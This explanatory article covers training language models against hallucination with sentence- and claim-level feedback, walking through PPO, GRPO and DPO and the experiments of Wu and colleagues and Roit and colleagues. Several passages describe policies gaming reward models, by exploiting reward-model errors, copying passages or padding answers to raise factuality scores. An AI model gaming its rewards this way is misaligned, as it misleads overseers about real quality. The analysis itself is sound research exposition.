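# Training language models against hallucination with sentence-level and claim-level feedback

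## What is fine-grained feedback on a hallucinated answer?

Fine-grained feedback is feedback on individual parts of a language model's answer, such as sentences, factual claims or words. Most training methods give the whole answer one score. Developers use fine-grained feedback mainly to reduce hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false or unsupported things in fluent prose. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) observes that false statements come mixed with true ones in the same response, so a single score doesn't show which parts are wrong.

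### Hallucination, factuality and faithfulness

Researchers on text generation borrowed the word "hallucination" from computer vision, where it once described something useful, such as filling in plausible detail to sharpen an image. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines it as text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source the model had to work from, and much later work starts from this definition. The survey distinguishes two kinds. An "intrinsic" hallucination contradicts the source, as when a summary dates the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 but the article gives 2019. An "extrinsic" hallucination adds something the source doesn't state, and may still be true. For example, a summary might state that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine when the article mentions that trials have started but not where.

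The field needs separate terms for faithfulness, which is agreement with a supplied text, and factuality, which is agreement with the world, because an answer can have one without the other. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) includes an example in which a supplied passage gives 2001 as the year Google was founded and the model answers 1998. The answer is factually correct but unfaithful to the passage.

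In practice, unsupported statements have often been false as well. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) studied one-sentence news summaries and found hallucinations in more than 70% of them. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. The models of 2020 were far weaker than today's, so the 90% figure may not apply to current systems.

Chatbots then began to answer from memory, without a source text, so the definition of hallucination had to broaden. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) calls it a "factuality hallucination" when a model credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone, and a "faithfulness hallucination" when a summary puts the origin of the Nile in mountain ranges although the supplied text puts it in the Great Lakes region.

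Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, object to this broader use of the term. They say a model hallucinates only when its output is inconsistent with its input or its training data. A model whose training data end in September 2023 will name Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. That has been wrong since Paris 2024, but they don't count it as a hallucination because it matches the training data. They make this distinction because the remedies differ. A model can hallucinate less by declining to answer when unsure, without knowing any more, while outdated knowledge calls for new documents. However, hardly anyone can check a statement against a model's full training data, and Bang and colleagues themselves use Wikipedia as a stand-in. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) favors the narrower definition and notes that the choice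 directly affects what a benchmark measures.

Work on training mostly needs a definition of hallucination that a checker can apply, and the broad sense works for this. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define hallucination as content that is fluent but factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. In this sense, a statement is a hallucination if it is false or if the source given to the model does not support it.

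### One wrong year in a short biography

Suppose somebody asks a model who Alan Turing was, and it produces these forty words:

> Alan Turing was born in London in 1911. He studied mathematics at King's College, Cambridge. In 1936 he described an abstract machine for carrying out computations. During the Second World War he helped break German ciphers at Bletchley Park.

Turing was born in 1912, and everything else in the answer is correct. A verifier (a person, a model or a pipeline of programs) can report the mistake at five levels.

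| Level | Feedback on the Turing answer | True words that share the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | The answer contains an error | 39 of 40 |
| Sentence | The first sentence is wrong, the other three are right | 7, including "London" |
| Claim | "Turing was born in 1911" is false, all other claims are true | Depends on how the claim maps onto the text |
| Span | "1911" is wrong | None |
| Token | The token or tokens that spell "1911" are wrong | None, or part of the year |

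A claim is the smallest statement in an answer that can be checked on its own. For example, "Alan Turing was born in London in 1911" contains two claims, one about the place of birth and one about the year. Claims are convenient for fact-checking because each has a clear verdict. But a claim is a restatement, and training acts on the words the model wrote, so a step called projection has to map each verdict back onto those words. Projection is awkward even in this short example, because "Alan Turing was born" is part of both the true claim about London and the false claim about 1911. A span, by contrast, is a continuous stretch of the answer itself, and can run from part of a word to several sentences.

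A language model reads and writes in tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. Some models would write "1911" as "19" followed by "11", in which case only the second token is wrong. Error localization means finding which sentence, claim, span or token is wrong. A verifier can miss an error, such as "1911", or raise a false alarm by flagging something correct, such as "Cambridge".

Feedback can be fine-grained about the kind of error as well as its location. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), which trained a question-answering model on errors that people had marked, uses the term in both senses. It distinguishes three kinds of error: text that is irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent; text that is false or unverifiable; and missing information. A sentence about the actor who played Turing in a film might be true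 but irrelevant. Omissions are harder to mark. The biography leaves out Turing's death in 1954, but that fact isn't missing from any particular word, so completeness has to be judged for the answer as a whole. Feedback can therefore be precise about the kind of error but vague about its location, or the reverse. If feedback covers only false statements, a model can get a better score by writing less.

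### From a verdict to a change in the model

At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, draws one, and continues. Training changes those probabilities. The model under training is called the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. With $x$ for the prompt and $y_t$ for the $t$-th token of the answer, the basic policy-gradient update moves the parameters in the direction

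$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

$A_t$ is the advantage of token $t$. If it is positive, the update makes the token more probable after the words that preceded it, and if it is negative, less probable. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much credit or blame each token should get. When "1911" gets a negative advantage, the probability it loses spreads over all other continuations, mainly those that were already probable, so the penalty alone does not teach the model the correct year, 1912. That year becomes more probable if it was among those continuations, or if the model writes it in another attempt and earns a reward.

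Proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes this update safe to repeat. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set it out as follows. The current model writes a batch of answers, and training reuses that batch for several updates. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of token $t$ under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. PPO maximises the average of

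$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a good token that started at a probability of 0.5 gets no further upward push once it reaches 0.6, and a bad token that started at 0.5 gets no further downward push once it falls to 0.4.

The advantages come from rewards. In the usual arrangement a separate reward model scores the finished answer with one number $R(x,y)$, and the reward for token $t$ is

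$$r_t = \mathbb{1}[t=T]\, R(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

The first term puts the whole score on the last token. The second penalizes the policy for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which keeps it from producing strange text that happens to score well. Another network, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come at each point. In the simplest case, a token's advantage is the reward received from that token onwards, minus the critic's estimate. Earlier rewards are left out because the token cannot influence them. A score on the last token can therefore affect the advantage of every token in the Turing answer, while a penalty at the end of the first sentence can affect only the eight words of that sentence.

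The critic is expensive. Shen and colleagues put the cost at roughly double the memory and computation, and it becomes unstable when rewards are rare or simply pass or fail. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops it. For each prompt the model writes a group of $G$ answers, and the advantage of answer $i$ is its score relative to the others,

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group. Every token of the answer receives this same number. PPO's clipping stays, and the drift penalty becomes a separate term of the objective.

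Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither a reward model nor fresh answers during training. It works from pairs in which one answer, $y_w$, is preferred and the other, $y_l$, rejected. Gu and colleagues give the loss as

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

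averaged over the pairs. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training lowers the loss by widening the gap between the two answers, each measured against the starting model.

### Why one bad score also hits the true words

Suppose a model trained using GRPO with a pass-or-fail score writes eight biographies of Turing. Three are free of error and score 1. Five, including the one above, contain a mistake and score 0. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each clean biography gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each faulty one about −0.77. In the biography above, that −0.77 applies to the correct "London", "Cambridge" and "Bletchley Park" as well as to the incorrect "1911". *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on rewarding and penalising single tokens, writes the factual part of the update as a sum over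 wrong tokens plus a sum over true ones, with the same negative factor in front of both.

DPO has a similar problem. As Gu and colleagues point out, the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its sentences, so training pushes down the true sentences in a rejected answer along with the false ones, and pushes up any false sentences in the preferred answer. If the two biographies share the opening "Alan Turing was born in London in" and first differ at the year, the terms for the shared opening cancel exactly. This cancellation is limited, though, because two answers that the model wrote separately rarely share the same wording for long.

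The damage partly averages out over many answers, so the argument for fine-grained feedback is easy to overstate. The eight advantages in the example sum to zero, so if all eight biographies contained the same sentence about Cambridge in the same surrounding text, its pushes up and down would roughly cancel. Shen and colleagues prove a related result for the policy gradient: rewards that came before a token add nothing to its expected update, only variance. The same reasoning covers any part of a score that the token could not affect. Once the biography has said 1911, a pass-or-fail score is lost, and training pushes down whatever follows, whether that is "Cambridge" in this attempt or "Oxford" in another.

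So on average such a score neither raises nor lowers the probability of the later words, and the model learns nothing from them about where Turing studied. The score still adds noise, and groups of eight are far too small to average it out. *OPPO* (2026), a paper on credit assignment in reasoning tasks, argues more generally that a single value for all tokens spreads the variance of the reward over every position, while token-level estimates concentrate the signal on the positions responsible for the result. Length also matters. A biography with twenty claims has more chances to fail than one with four, so true details that appear mostly in long answers are discouraged more often than encouraged, and no amount of averaging corrects this. Li and colleagues warn that models may learn to give shorter and more cautious answers for this reason.

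### How small the wrong part is

How much fine-grained feedback matters depends on how errors are distributed. In a pilot study, Li and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on FinLLM-Eval, a financial benchmark which requires answers based on supplied figures. Wrong tokens made up 2.77% of an answer on average, with a median of 1.87%. Yet 94.7% of the groups of eight sampled answers contained at least one hallucinated answer. Groups with five or more hallucinated answers accounted for 76.6% of all hallucinations.

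The paper does not state whether the small percentage is an average that includes answers without errors. If it does, the share within faulty answers is higher. The percentage also depends on what counts as wrong. In their training method, Li and colleagues mark only the minimal faulty words, such as "11.4%" in a sentence about falling revenue, and counting whole false claims would give a larger share. The result also comes from only one model and one set of questions dense with numbers. Still, the pattern is a problem for a pass-or-fail score. When all eight answers contain an error, the standard deviation of their scores is zero and GRPO has no advantage to compute, even if one answer has a single wrong digit and another is mostly invented.

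A hypothetical answer has 500 tokens. Of these, 14 are wrong, 186 belong to claims that the source supports, and 300 are connecting words, headings and other text that states nothing checkable. The wrong tokens make up 2.8% of the answer, close to the pilot average. If the whole answer receives an advantage of −1, the downward pushes on its tokens add up as follows.

| Tokens | Number | Total advantage from one score of −1 |
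|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 14 | −14 |
| In supported claims | 186 | −186 |
| Nothing checkable | 300 | −300 |

A penalty on the whole answer falls on more than 13 tokens that state something true for every wrong token. If the verifier has correctly identified the 14 wrong tokens, token-level feedback could give −1 to those and leave the other 486 alone, or give the 186 true tokens a separate reward.

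## How did Wu and colleagues train a model on marked errors?

Wu and colleagues paid people to mark errors in a model's answers so that training could penalize only the wrong parts. They trained reward models to reproduce the marks, then used those reward models to train the model with PPO. They posted the paper in June 2023 and presented it at NeurIPS that year, though later work sometimes cites it as 2024.

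The experiment is an early one, and its design remains more relevant than its results. The researchers trained T5-large, an open model from Google with fewer than a billion parameters. Even then, when they read ChatGPT's answers to the same questions, they found them mostly concise and factual, though short on background.

### What the annotators marked

The dataset, QA-Feedback, takes its questions from ASQA, a collection of ambiguous factual questions with long answers written by people. One question is when the French joined the American Revolution on the colonists' side. France secretly shipped supplies from 1775 but didn't sign a treaty of alliance until 1778, so a good answer has to explain both dates. Each question comes with Wikipedia passages that contain the relevant information. The dataset has 3,853 questions for training, 500 for development and 948 for testing. The human-written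 answers average about 65 words.

Annotators marked a statement as a factual error if the passages contradicted it or did not mention it, unless it was common sense. Wu and colleagues therefore use "factuality" to mean faithfulness to the supplied passages.

The researchers first trained T5-large on 1,000 of the human-written answers. The model then answered the remaining 2,853 training questions and the 500 development questions. Fifteen Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, chosen through a qualification task that drew about 70 submissions, marked one answer per question. They highlighted as few words as possible for each error and labeled the error irrelevant, repetitive, incoherent, inconsistent with the passages, or unverifiable. They also pointed to passage sentences containing information the answer should have included, and rewrote the answer to fix everything they had marked.

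Wu and colleagues grouped irrelevance, repetition and incoherence as relevance errors, and the other two labels as factual errors. Of the marked spans, 76% were relevance errors and 24% were factual errors. Three quarters of the answers were also incomplete. The 24% understates how often the model was wrong, because annotators did not check the facts in a span they had marked as irrelevant. If a biography of Turing named the wrong actor in a film about him, the annotator would label the remark irrelevant and not record the wrong name.

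Two workers separately annotated 300 of the answers, and their agreement on the exact boundaries of errors was low. It is easy to see how this happens. In the Turing biography, one reader might highlight "1911", another "in 1911" and a third "born in London in 1911", although all three have noticed the same mistake. The workers agreed far more often about larger units:

| Question | Unit | Same verdict from both workers |
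|---|---|---|
| Does it contain a relevance error? | Sub-sentence | 83% |
| Does it contain a factual error? | Sentence | 92% |
| Is any information missing? | Whole answer | 85% |

A sub-sentence is a piece of a sentence between commas or semicolons. Because of these results, Wu and colleagues gave up exact spans and used the units in the table for their rewards.

These percentages include chance agreement. In the data that later trained the reward models, about 48% of sub-sentences had a relevance error and 32% of sentences had a factual error. Two people marking errors at random at those rates would agree about 50% of the time on relevance and 57% on factual errors, so the workers did much better than chance. Agreement still doesn't prove that the marks are correct, since two readers can overlook the same error. Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing and Mitigating Errors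 in Long-form Question Answering*, later released HaluQuestQA, another dataset of long answers that marks where errors occur.

### What the marks cost

For comparison, the same workers also gave ordinary preference feedback. They saw four answers to a question and chose the better one in each of the six possible pairs, with ties allowed. This took about six minutes per question, the same as marking the errors in one answer. Either task cost about $1.65 per question, or $16.50 an hour. At these rates, marking errors for all 3,353 questions took about 335 hours and cost about $5,500. Writing an answer from scratch takes about 15 minutes per question.

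So marking errors took workers no longer than giving preferences, at least in this setting, where the answers were short and the evidence was already on the screen. Workers also saw ASQA's human-written answer in both tasks, which may have saved them time. Marking errors in a long answer without supplied passages would require research and take more than six minutes.

### Three reward models

During training, the policy generates about 80,000 answers, far too many for people to mark, so reward models score them instead. Wu and colleagues built one reward model for each category, all from Longformer-base, a network that classifies long texts but does not generate text.

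The relevance model reads the question and the answer, with a separator in front of each sub-sentence. At each separator it predicts whether the next sub-sentence contains a relevance error, and gives −1 for an error and +1 otherwise. In the training data, a sub-sentence counted as an error if any marked span overlapped it. The researchers discarded marks shorter than five words, which mostly carried little information or came from very strict workers.

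The factuality model works the same way on whole sentences, and also takes the passages as input. Its training data contained 1,600 sentences with errors and 3,411 without. Wu and colleagues left out sentences with only a relevance error, because nobody had checked their facts. But when the model supplies rewards, it has to score every sentence, including irrelevant ones.

The completeness model gives one score for the whole answer. The researchers trained it on 6,821 pairs of answers, which they built using the workers' corrections. They matched each part of a corrected answer to the most similar passage sentence to list the passage sentences that a complete answer should use. They then sampled four new answers from the starting model, matched them to the passages in the same way, and paired them so that the preferred answer missed fewer of the listed sentences.

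The factuality model was right about 77.8% of sentences in the development set, with an F1 score of 67.5. F1 combines the share of flagged sentences that are wrong with the share of wrong sentences that the model flags. If the F1 score is for the "has error" class, as it is for the relevance model, the two figures imply that out of 100 sentences, the model correctly flags about 23 and correctly passes about 55. The other 22 are misses and false alarms.

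The researchers looked at 20 of the model's mistakes and found that many involved abstractive sentences, which reword the passage instead of copying it. The model did better on the most important sentences, those that answered the question directly rather than giving background. These contained over 80% of the factual errors that people had marked, and the model caught over 80% of those errors.

The factuality model's mistakes affect what the policy learns. If the factuality model tends to misjudge paraphrases, copying from the passages is a more reliable way for the policy to get reward. T5-large already copied a great deal before reinforcement learning, so the factuality model probably made it copy even more.

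### Where each reward lands

The reward for token $t$ combines the three models:

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}[t=T_j^k]\; w_k\, R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Here $k$ indexes the reward models (relevance, factuality and completeness). Reward model $k$ has weight $w_k$ and divides the answer into $L_k$ segments. $T_j^k$ is the position of the last token in segment $j$, and $R_k$ is the reward model's score for that segment. The final term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. With one reward model and one segment covering the whole answer, the formula becomes the response-level reward of ordinary PPO.

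The main experiment used weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. Suppose the Turing answer consists of only its first two sentences: "Alan Turing was born in London in 1911. He studied mathematics at King's College, Cambridge." The relevance model flags nothing, the factuality model flags the wrong year, and the completeness model gives −0.2 because most of Turing's life is missing. The language model then receives rewards at three points in the answer.

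| Last token of | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Alan Turing was born in London in 1911." | +0.3 | −0.5 | | −0.2 |
| "He studied mathematics at King's College," | +0.3 | | | +0.3 |
| "Cambridge." | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.06 | +0.74 |

All other tokens receive only the drift penalty. The comma after "King's College" receives a reward because it ends a sub-sentence, while the factuality model gives its reward only at the full stop.

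PPO then has to turn these rewards into advantages, which it does with

$$A_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} (\gamma\lambda)^{t'-t}\,\big(r_{t'} + \gamma V(s_{t'+1}) - V(s_{t'})\big).$$

$V(s_t)$ is the critic's estimate, just before token $t$, of the reward still to come. The bracket measures how much better or worse one step turned out than the critic predicted. Each token gets the sum of these differences from its own position on, with later ones counting less. Wu and colleagues settled on $\lambda = 0.95$ for fine-grained training. If $\gamma$ is 1 and each word or full stop is one token, the difference at the end of the first sentence counts 95% for "1911", 86% for "London" and 66% for "Alan". The correct birthplace is therefore penalised nearly as much as the wrong year.

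The critic can improve on this. If it has learned that a year at odds with the passages will lower the reward, its estimate drops as soon as "1911" appears. That token is then penalized, but later words such as "Cambridge" are not. "London" is still penalized because it comes before the drop and its score includes everything that follows. As with a score for the whole answer, though, this penalty tends to average out over many answers.

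The formula also adds up rewards without dividing by length, which can encourage a model to say more even when some of what it says is false. For example, the commas in "Alan Turing, born in London in 1911, was a mathematician" split it into three sub-sentences. If the relevance model accepts all three, they add 0.9 and the false year subtracts 0.5, so the sentence gains 0.4 overall. Correcting the year would add another 1.0, but the false sentence still earns more than leaving the sentence out. This follows from the weights Wu and colleagues used, though they do not discuss it.

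### What training changed

Wu and colleagues compared four models. One was the starting model. Another, trained only by imitation, learned from the human-written answers to all 3,853 training questions. The remaining two took the starting model further with PPO, one with the fine-grained rewards and one with a single reward model trained on the workers' preferences. Training on preferences in this way is the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The results on the test set, averaged over three runs, were:

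| Model | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.513 | 0.749 | −0.053 | 48.96 |
| Trained on all human answers | 0.508 | 0.756 | 0.044 | 49.63 |
| Preference RLHF | 0.482 | 0.781 | 0.101 | 49.84 |
| Fine-grained RLHF | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 49.93 |

The relevance score is the share of sub-sentences that the relevance reward model accepts, and the factuality score is the share of sentences that the factuality reward model accepts. ROUGE, which measures overlap in wording with the human-written answer, hardly differs between the models. The factuality reward model rejected 25.1% of sentences from the starting model, 21.9% from the model after preference training and 18.4% from the model after fine-grained training.

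These scores are biased toward the fine-grained method, because it trained against the same reward models that produced them. A policy can raise its score by exploiting the reward models' mistakes as well as by making fewer errors. The human evaluation is better evidence. The same group of workers marked errors in answers to 200 test questions and also found the fewest factual errors after fine-grained training. Preference training also greatly reduced factual errors compared with the starting model, but it increased irrelevance and repetition. Fine-grained training reduced those slightly at best.

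When asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, the starting model gave Arthur Meighen's term as 1920 to 1926. After fine-grained training, it gave his two separate terms, from July 1920 to December 1921 and from June to September 1926. The preference-trained model also gave the correct terms and added a sentence about his years as party leader.

The workers also compared answers side by side. They judged the fine-grained model's answer more complete than the preference-trained model's in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with ties in the other 71%. Chance would rarely produce a split this uneven, with 39 wins and 19 losses. They judged the fine-grained model's answer better overall in 30.5% of cases, worse in 24.5% and equal in 45%. This difference is not statistically significant, according to Wu (2024), *Human-Centered Interactive Information Seeking*, a dissertation by the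 paper's first author. With 61 wins and 49 losses, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time.

People found fewer factual errors and less missing information in the answers from fine-grained training, but did not clearly prefer those answers overall. Preference training had a built-in advantage on overall quality, because its reward model was trained to predict it. Fine-grained training still at least matched preference training on overall quality, and it produced fewer of the kinds of errors it targeted.

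### Rewards in competition

Of the three rewards, only the factuality reward rose steadily during training. The relevance reward rose for about 250 steps and then fell, while the completeness reward fell and then rose. Wu and colleagues suggest that these two conflict because the relevance reward encourages the model to leave material out, while the completeness reward encourages it to include more.

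They tested this by removing one reward model at a time. These are the results on the development set:

| Training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 96.7 |
| All three rewards | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 101.8 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179.3 |
| Without factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78.1 |
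| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 93.9 |

Without the relevance reward, answers grew from about 102 to 179 in length as the model copied large parts of the passages. Without the factuality reward, the model answered the question directly but used the passages less and hallucinated often, and its factuality score fell below that of the starting model. For example, one question was how much it cost to raise the *Costa Concordia*, a cruise ship that ran aground in 2012. According to the passages, the disaster cost about $2 billion in total, including compensation, towing and scrapping. The model trained without the factuality reward gave a short, relevant answer, but wrongly gave $2 billion as the cost of raising the ship.

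Small changes to the weights had similar effects. With the other weights fixed, raising the relevance weight from 0.3 to 0.4 reduced the average length on the test set from 98.7 to 74.9 and the factuality score from 0.816 to 0.760, close to where it started. Lowering the weight to 0.2 raised the length to 109.6 and the factuality score to 0.860. Wu and colleagues present this as a way to adjust a model to different users. The factuality score therefore also depends heavily on a weight unrelated to facts.

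Part of the reason may be that the factuality score is the share of sentences that are true, so a model can raise it by adding true background copied from the passages while the direct answer stays wrong. For example, an answer with one false sentence out of four scores 0.75, and adding two true sentences raises the score to 0.83.

However, dilution explains little of the main result. The model trained with all three rewards wrote answers only about 5% longer than the starting model's on the development set. If all the added text had been true and nothing else had changed, the factuality score would have risen from 0.735 to about 0.75, well short of the 0.825 that Wu and colleagues measured. The model trained without the relevance reward wrote far more but scored only 0.771, which also suggests that length alone isn't enough to reach that score.

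### What the comparison isolates

The fine-grained model did better than the preference-trained one, but the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from locating errors, because the two methods differed in several ways. The fine-grained rewards arrived at the end of each segment instead of the end of the answer, and they separated three kinds of error. The annotations also differed. Workers marked defects for the fine-grained rewards and chose between answers for the preference reward. The researchers also tuned the PPO settings separately for each method and ended up with different drift penalties and values of $\lambda$.

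The reward models also differed in accuracy. The preference model predicted the workers' choices 57.2% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and the completeness model reached 70.9% on its own pairs. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that people judge specific defects more consistently than overall quality. This is plausible, and it is an advantage of asking about defects, but it is separate from the advantage of knowing where an error is. The two percentages also aren't fully comparable, because the completeness model trained on pairs from an automatic matching procedure, which may follow a more regular pattern than human choices.

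A cleaner test would keep the three reward models, add up all their rewards, and give the policy the total at the end of the answer. If a policy trained this way did as well as the fine-grained one, the location of the rewards would have contributed little. Wu and colleagues did not include this test for question answering.

Their other experiment comes closer. They trained GPT-2 large to write less toxic text, using the same automatic toxicity scorer either once at the end or after every sentence. Each sentence's reward was the change in toxicity it caused. Sentence rewards cut the toxicity score to 0.081, against 0.130 with one reward at the end, and produced more fluent text. The sentence rewards add up to the single reward, apart from a constant, so the main difference is where in the text the rewards are given, although the researchers again tuned the drift penalty separately. Toxicity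 is also easier to locate than a false claim, because a scorer can usually detect it without checking a source.

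## How did Roit and colleagues train a summariser with an entailment model?

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, got their feedback from an entailment model rather than from paid annotators, as Wu and colleagues had. An entailment model is a classifier that judges whether one text follows from another, in this case whether a summary follows from a news article. The reward concerns only one kind of error, unsupported content, and it doesn't show where in the summary the error is, because each summary gets a single score at its last token.

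The survey *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) describes a 2018 summarizer, built before Roit and colleagues' paper, that was trained with an entailment score as the reward. Other early work measured entailment against a human-written reference summary. Roit and colleagues compared each summary with the article, so their method can also train on articles that have no human-written summary.

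### Summaries that teach hallucination

The main experiments used XSum, a dataset of 200,000 BBC news articles. The first sentence of each article serves as the summary and the rest as the source. The first sentence may contain a name or figure that the rest of the article doesn't repeat, so a model trained to imitate it also learns to add details from outside the source. Raters in the study judged only 23.6% of a sample of these human-written summaries to be fully supported.

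Roit and colleagues first trained T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, to imitate the XSum summaries. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

### The reward and its weight

The entailment model was another T5 with 11 billion parameters, which came from *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of methods for checking texts against a source. It reads the article and the summary and answers "1" for supported or "0" for unsupported. The reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to "1", combined with the usual drift penalty:

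$$r_t = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{1}[t=T]\,\log P(\text{entailed}\mid x,y) \;-\; \alpha \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Here $x$ is the article, $y$ is the summary and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the supervised model. A summary scores 0 if the classifier assigns a probability of 100% to entailment, −0.69 at 50%, and −4.6 at 1%.

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much drift a gain in entailment can justify. Its effect is easier to see in the policy that would maximize this reward. By a standard result for rewards with this kind of penalty, that policy gives each summary a probability proportional to

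$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; P(\text{entailed}\mid x,y)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}.$$

The exponent is 9 when $\alpha$ is 0.1 and 4 when $\alpha$ is 0.2. Suppose the supervised model is equally likely to write two summaries, and the classifier gives one a 90% chance of being supported and the other 50%. The ideal policy, which real training only approximates, writes the first about 200 times as often as the second at $\alpha = 0.1$ and about 10 times as often at $\alpha = 0.2$.

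Roit and colleagues trained a lightly regularized model with $\alpha = 0.1$ and a sampling temperature of 1, and a strongly regularized one with $\alpha = 0.2$ and a temperature of 0.3. A lower temperature keeps sampling closer to the most probable words, so the difference between the two models reflects both regularization and temperature. In a wider sweep, a smaller $\alpha$ and a higher temperature were each associated with more entailment and less overlap with the reference summaries.

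### Why one score at the end was tolerable

Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) explain in *PrefixNLI* that the entailment reward was zero on every token except the last because entailment models are trained on complete sentences. Roit and colleagues also summed the drift penalty, which the formula assigns token by token, and applied the total to the whole summary because this made training more stable. As a result, neither part of the reward gave feedback on individual words.

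Roit and colleagues left credit assignment to the learning algorithm, a policy gradient with a critic. It used the same advantage formula as Wu and colleagues, with $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. A difference between the final reward and the critic's prediction therefore has a weight of 36% in the advantage of a token twenty places earlier. XSum summaries are single sentences of about twenty words, so the final reward has a substantial effect on every token's advantage. In an answer of 200 tokens, the same difference would have a weight of less than 0.01% at the first token, whose advantage would depend almost entirely on how the critic's estimate changed along the way.

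For longer texts, Roit and colleagues name two alternatives. In one, a program picks phrases in the summary, writes a question that each phrase answers, answers the questions from the article and compares its answers with the phrases. A mismatch identifies a specific phrase, so training could penalize only that phrase's tokens. This method takes much longer than the entailment model's single pass over the article and summary.

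The other alternative divides both texts into smaller blocks and scores them against each other. SummaC, which *TRUE* describes, compares every summary sentence with every article sentence and scores each summary sentence by its best match. It normally then averages these scores. Claim-by-claim verification divides the text into even smaller pieces.

Harary and colleagues later trained an entailment model for unfinished sentences. They count a fragment as entailed if it could sensibly be completed into a sentence that follows from the source, so the label should change at the first unsupported detail. On fragments covering up to about the first third of a sentence, where detection is hardest, their model reached an F1 score of 27.0 for unsupported text, compared with 4.9 before training on fragments. They used the entailment model to steer a language model's word choice during generation,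 and suggest token-level reinforcement learning as future work.

### What training changed

The results for T5-XXL on XSum were:

| Training | Entailment rate | Q² | Human attribution | ROUGE-1 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 63.9 | 41.1 | 27.3 | 45.3 | 21.7 |
| Supervised, filtered data | 74.5 | 43.0 | 31.3 | 43.8 | 20.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, strongly regularized | 83.2 | 48.4 | 39.0 | 44.8 | 20.1 |
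| Reinforcement learning, lightly regularized | 94.7 | 54.8 | 56.6 | 41.8 | 17.7 |

The entailment rate is the percentage of summaries that are more than 50% likely to be supported, according to the entailment model. Like Wu and colleagues' automatic scores, it favors the models trained to score well on it. Q², a separate score that uses the question-answering method, rose less. Human attribution is the percentage of ratings that found a summary fully supported by its article. Three people rated each model's summaries of the same 100 articles and were told to answer "no" if a summary deviated even slightly from its article.

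All three raters agreed on attribution for 60% of the examples. Roit and colleagues give margins of error of 5 to 6 points, calculated as if the 300 ratings of each model were independent. The three ratings of each summary aren't independent, so the true margins are wider. Even if they were twice as wide, the rise from 27.3% to 56.6% would still be clear.

The entailment model was much more useful as a reward than as a filter for training data. Roit and colleagues tested filtering by removing every training summary that the entailment model rejected, which left 60% of the dataset, and training a summariser on the rest by imitation. Human ratings of its attribution were only four points higher than for the ordinary supervised model. The reward probably worked better because the entailment model was then scoring the summariser's own mistakes.

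The lightly regularized model lost 3.5 points of ROUGE-1 against the reference summaries. The lower score doesn't necessarily mean its summaries were worse, because raters found most of the references unsupported. They judged that 78.0% of the model's summaries captured the article's main idea, up from 61.6% for the supervised model, and that 61.0% were concise, up from 35.0%.

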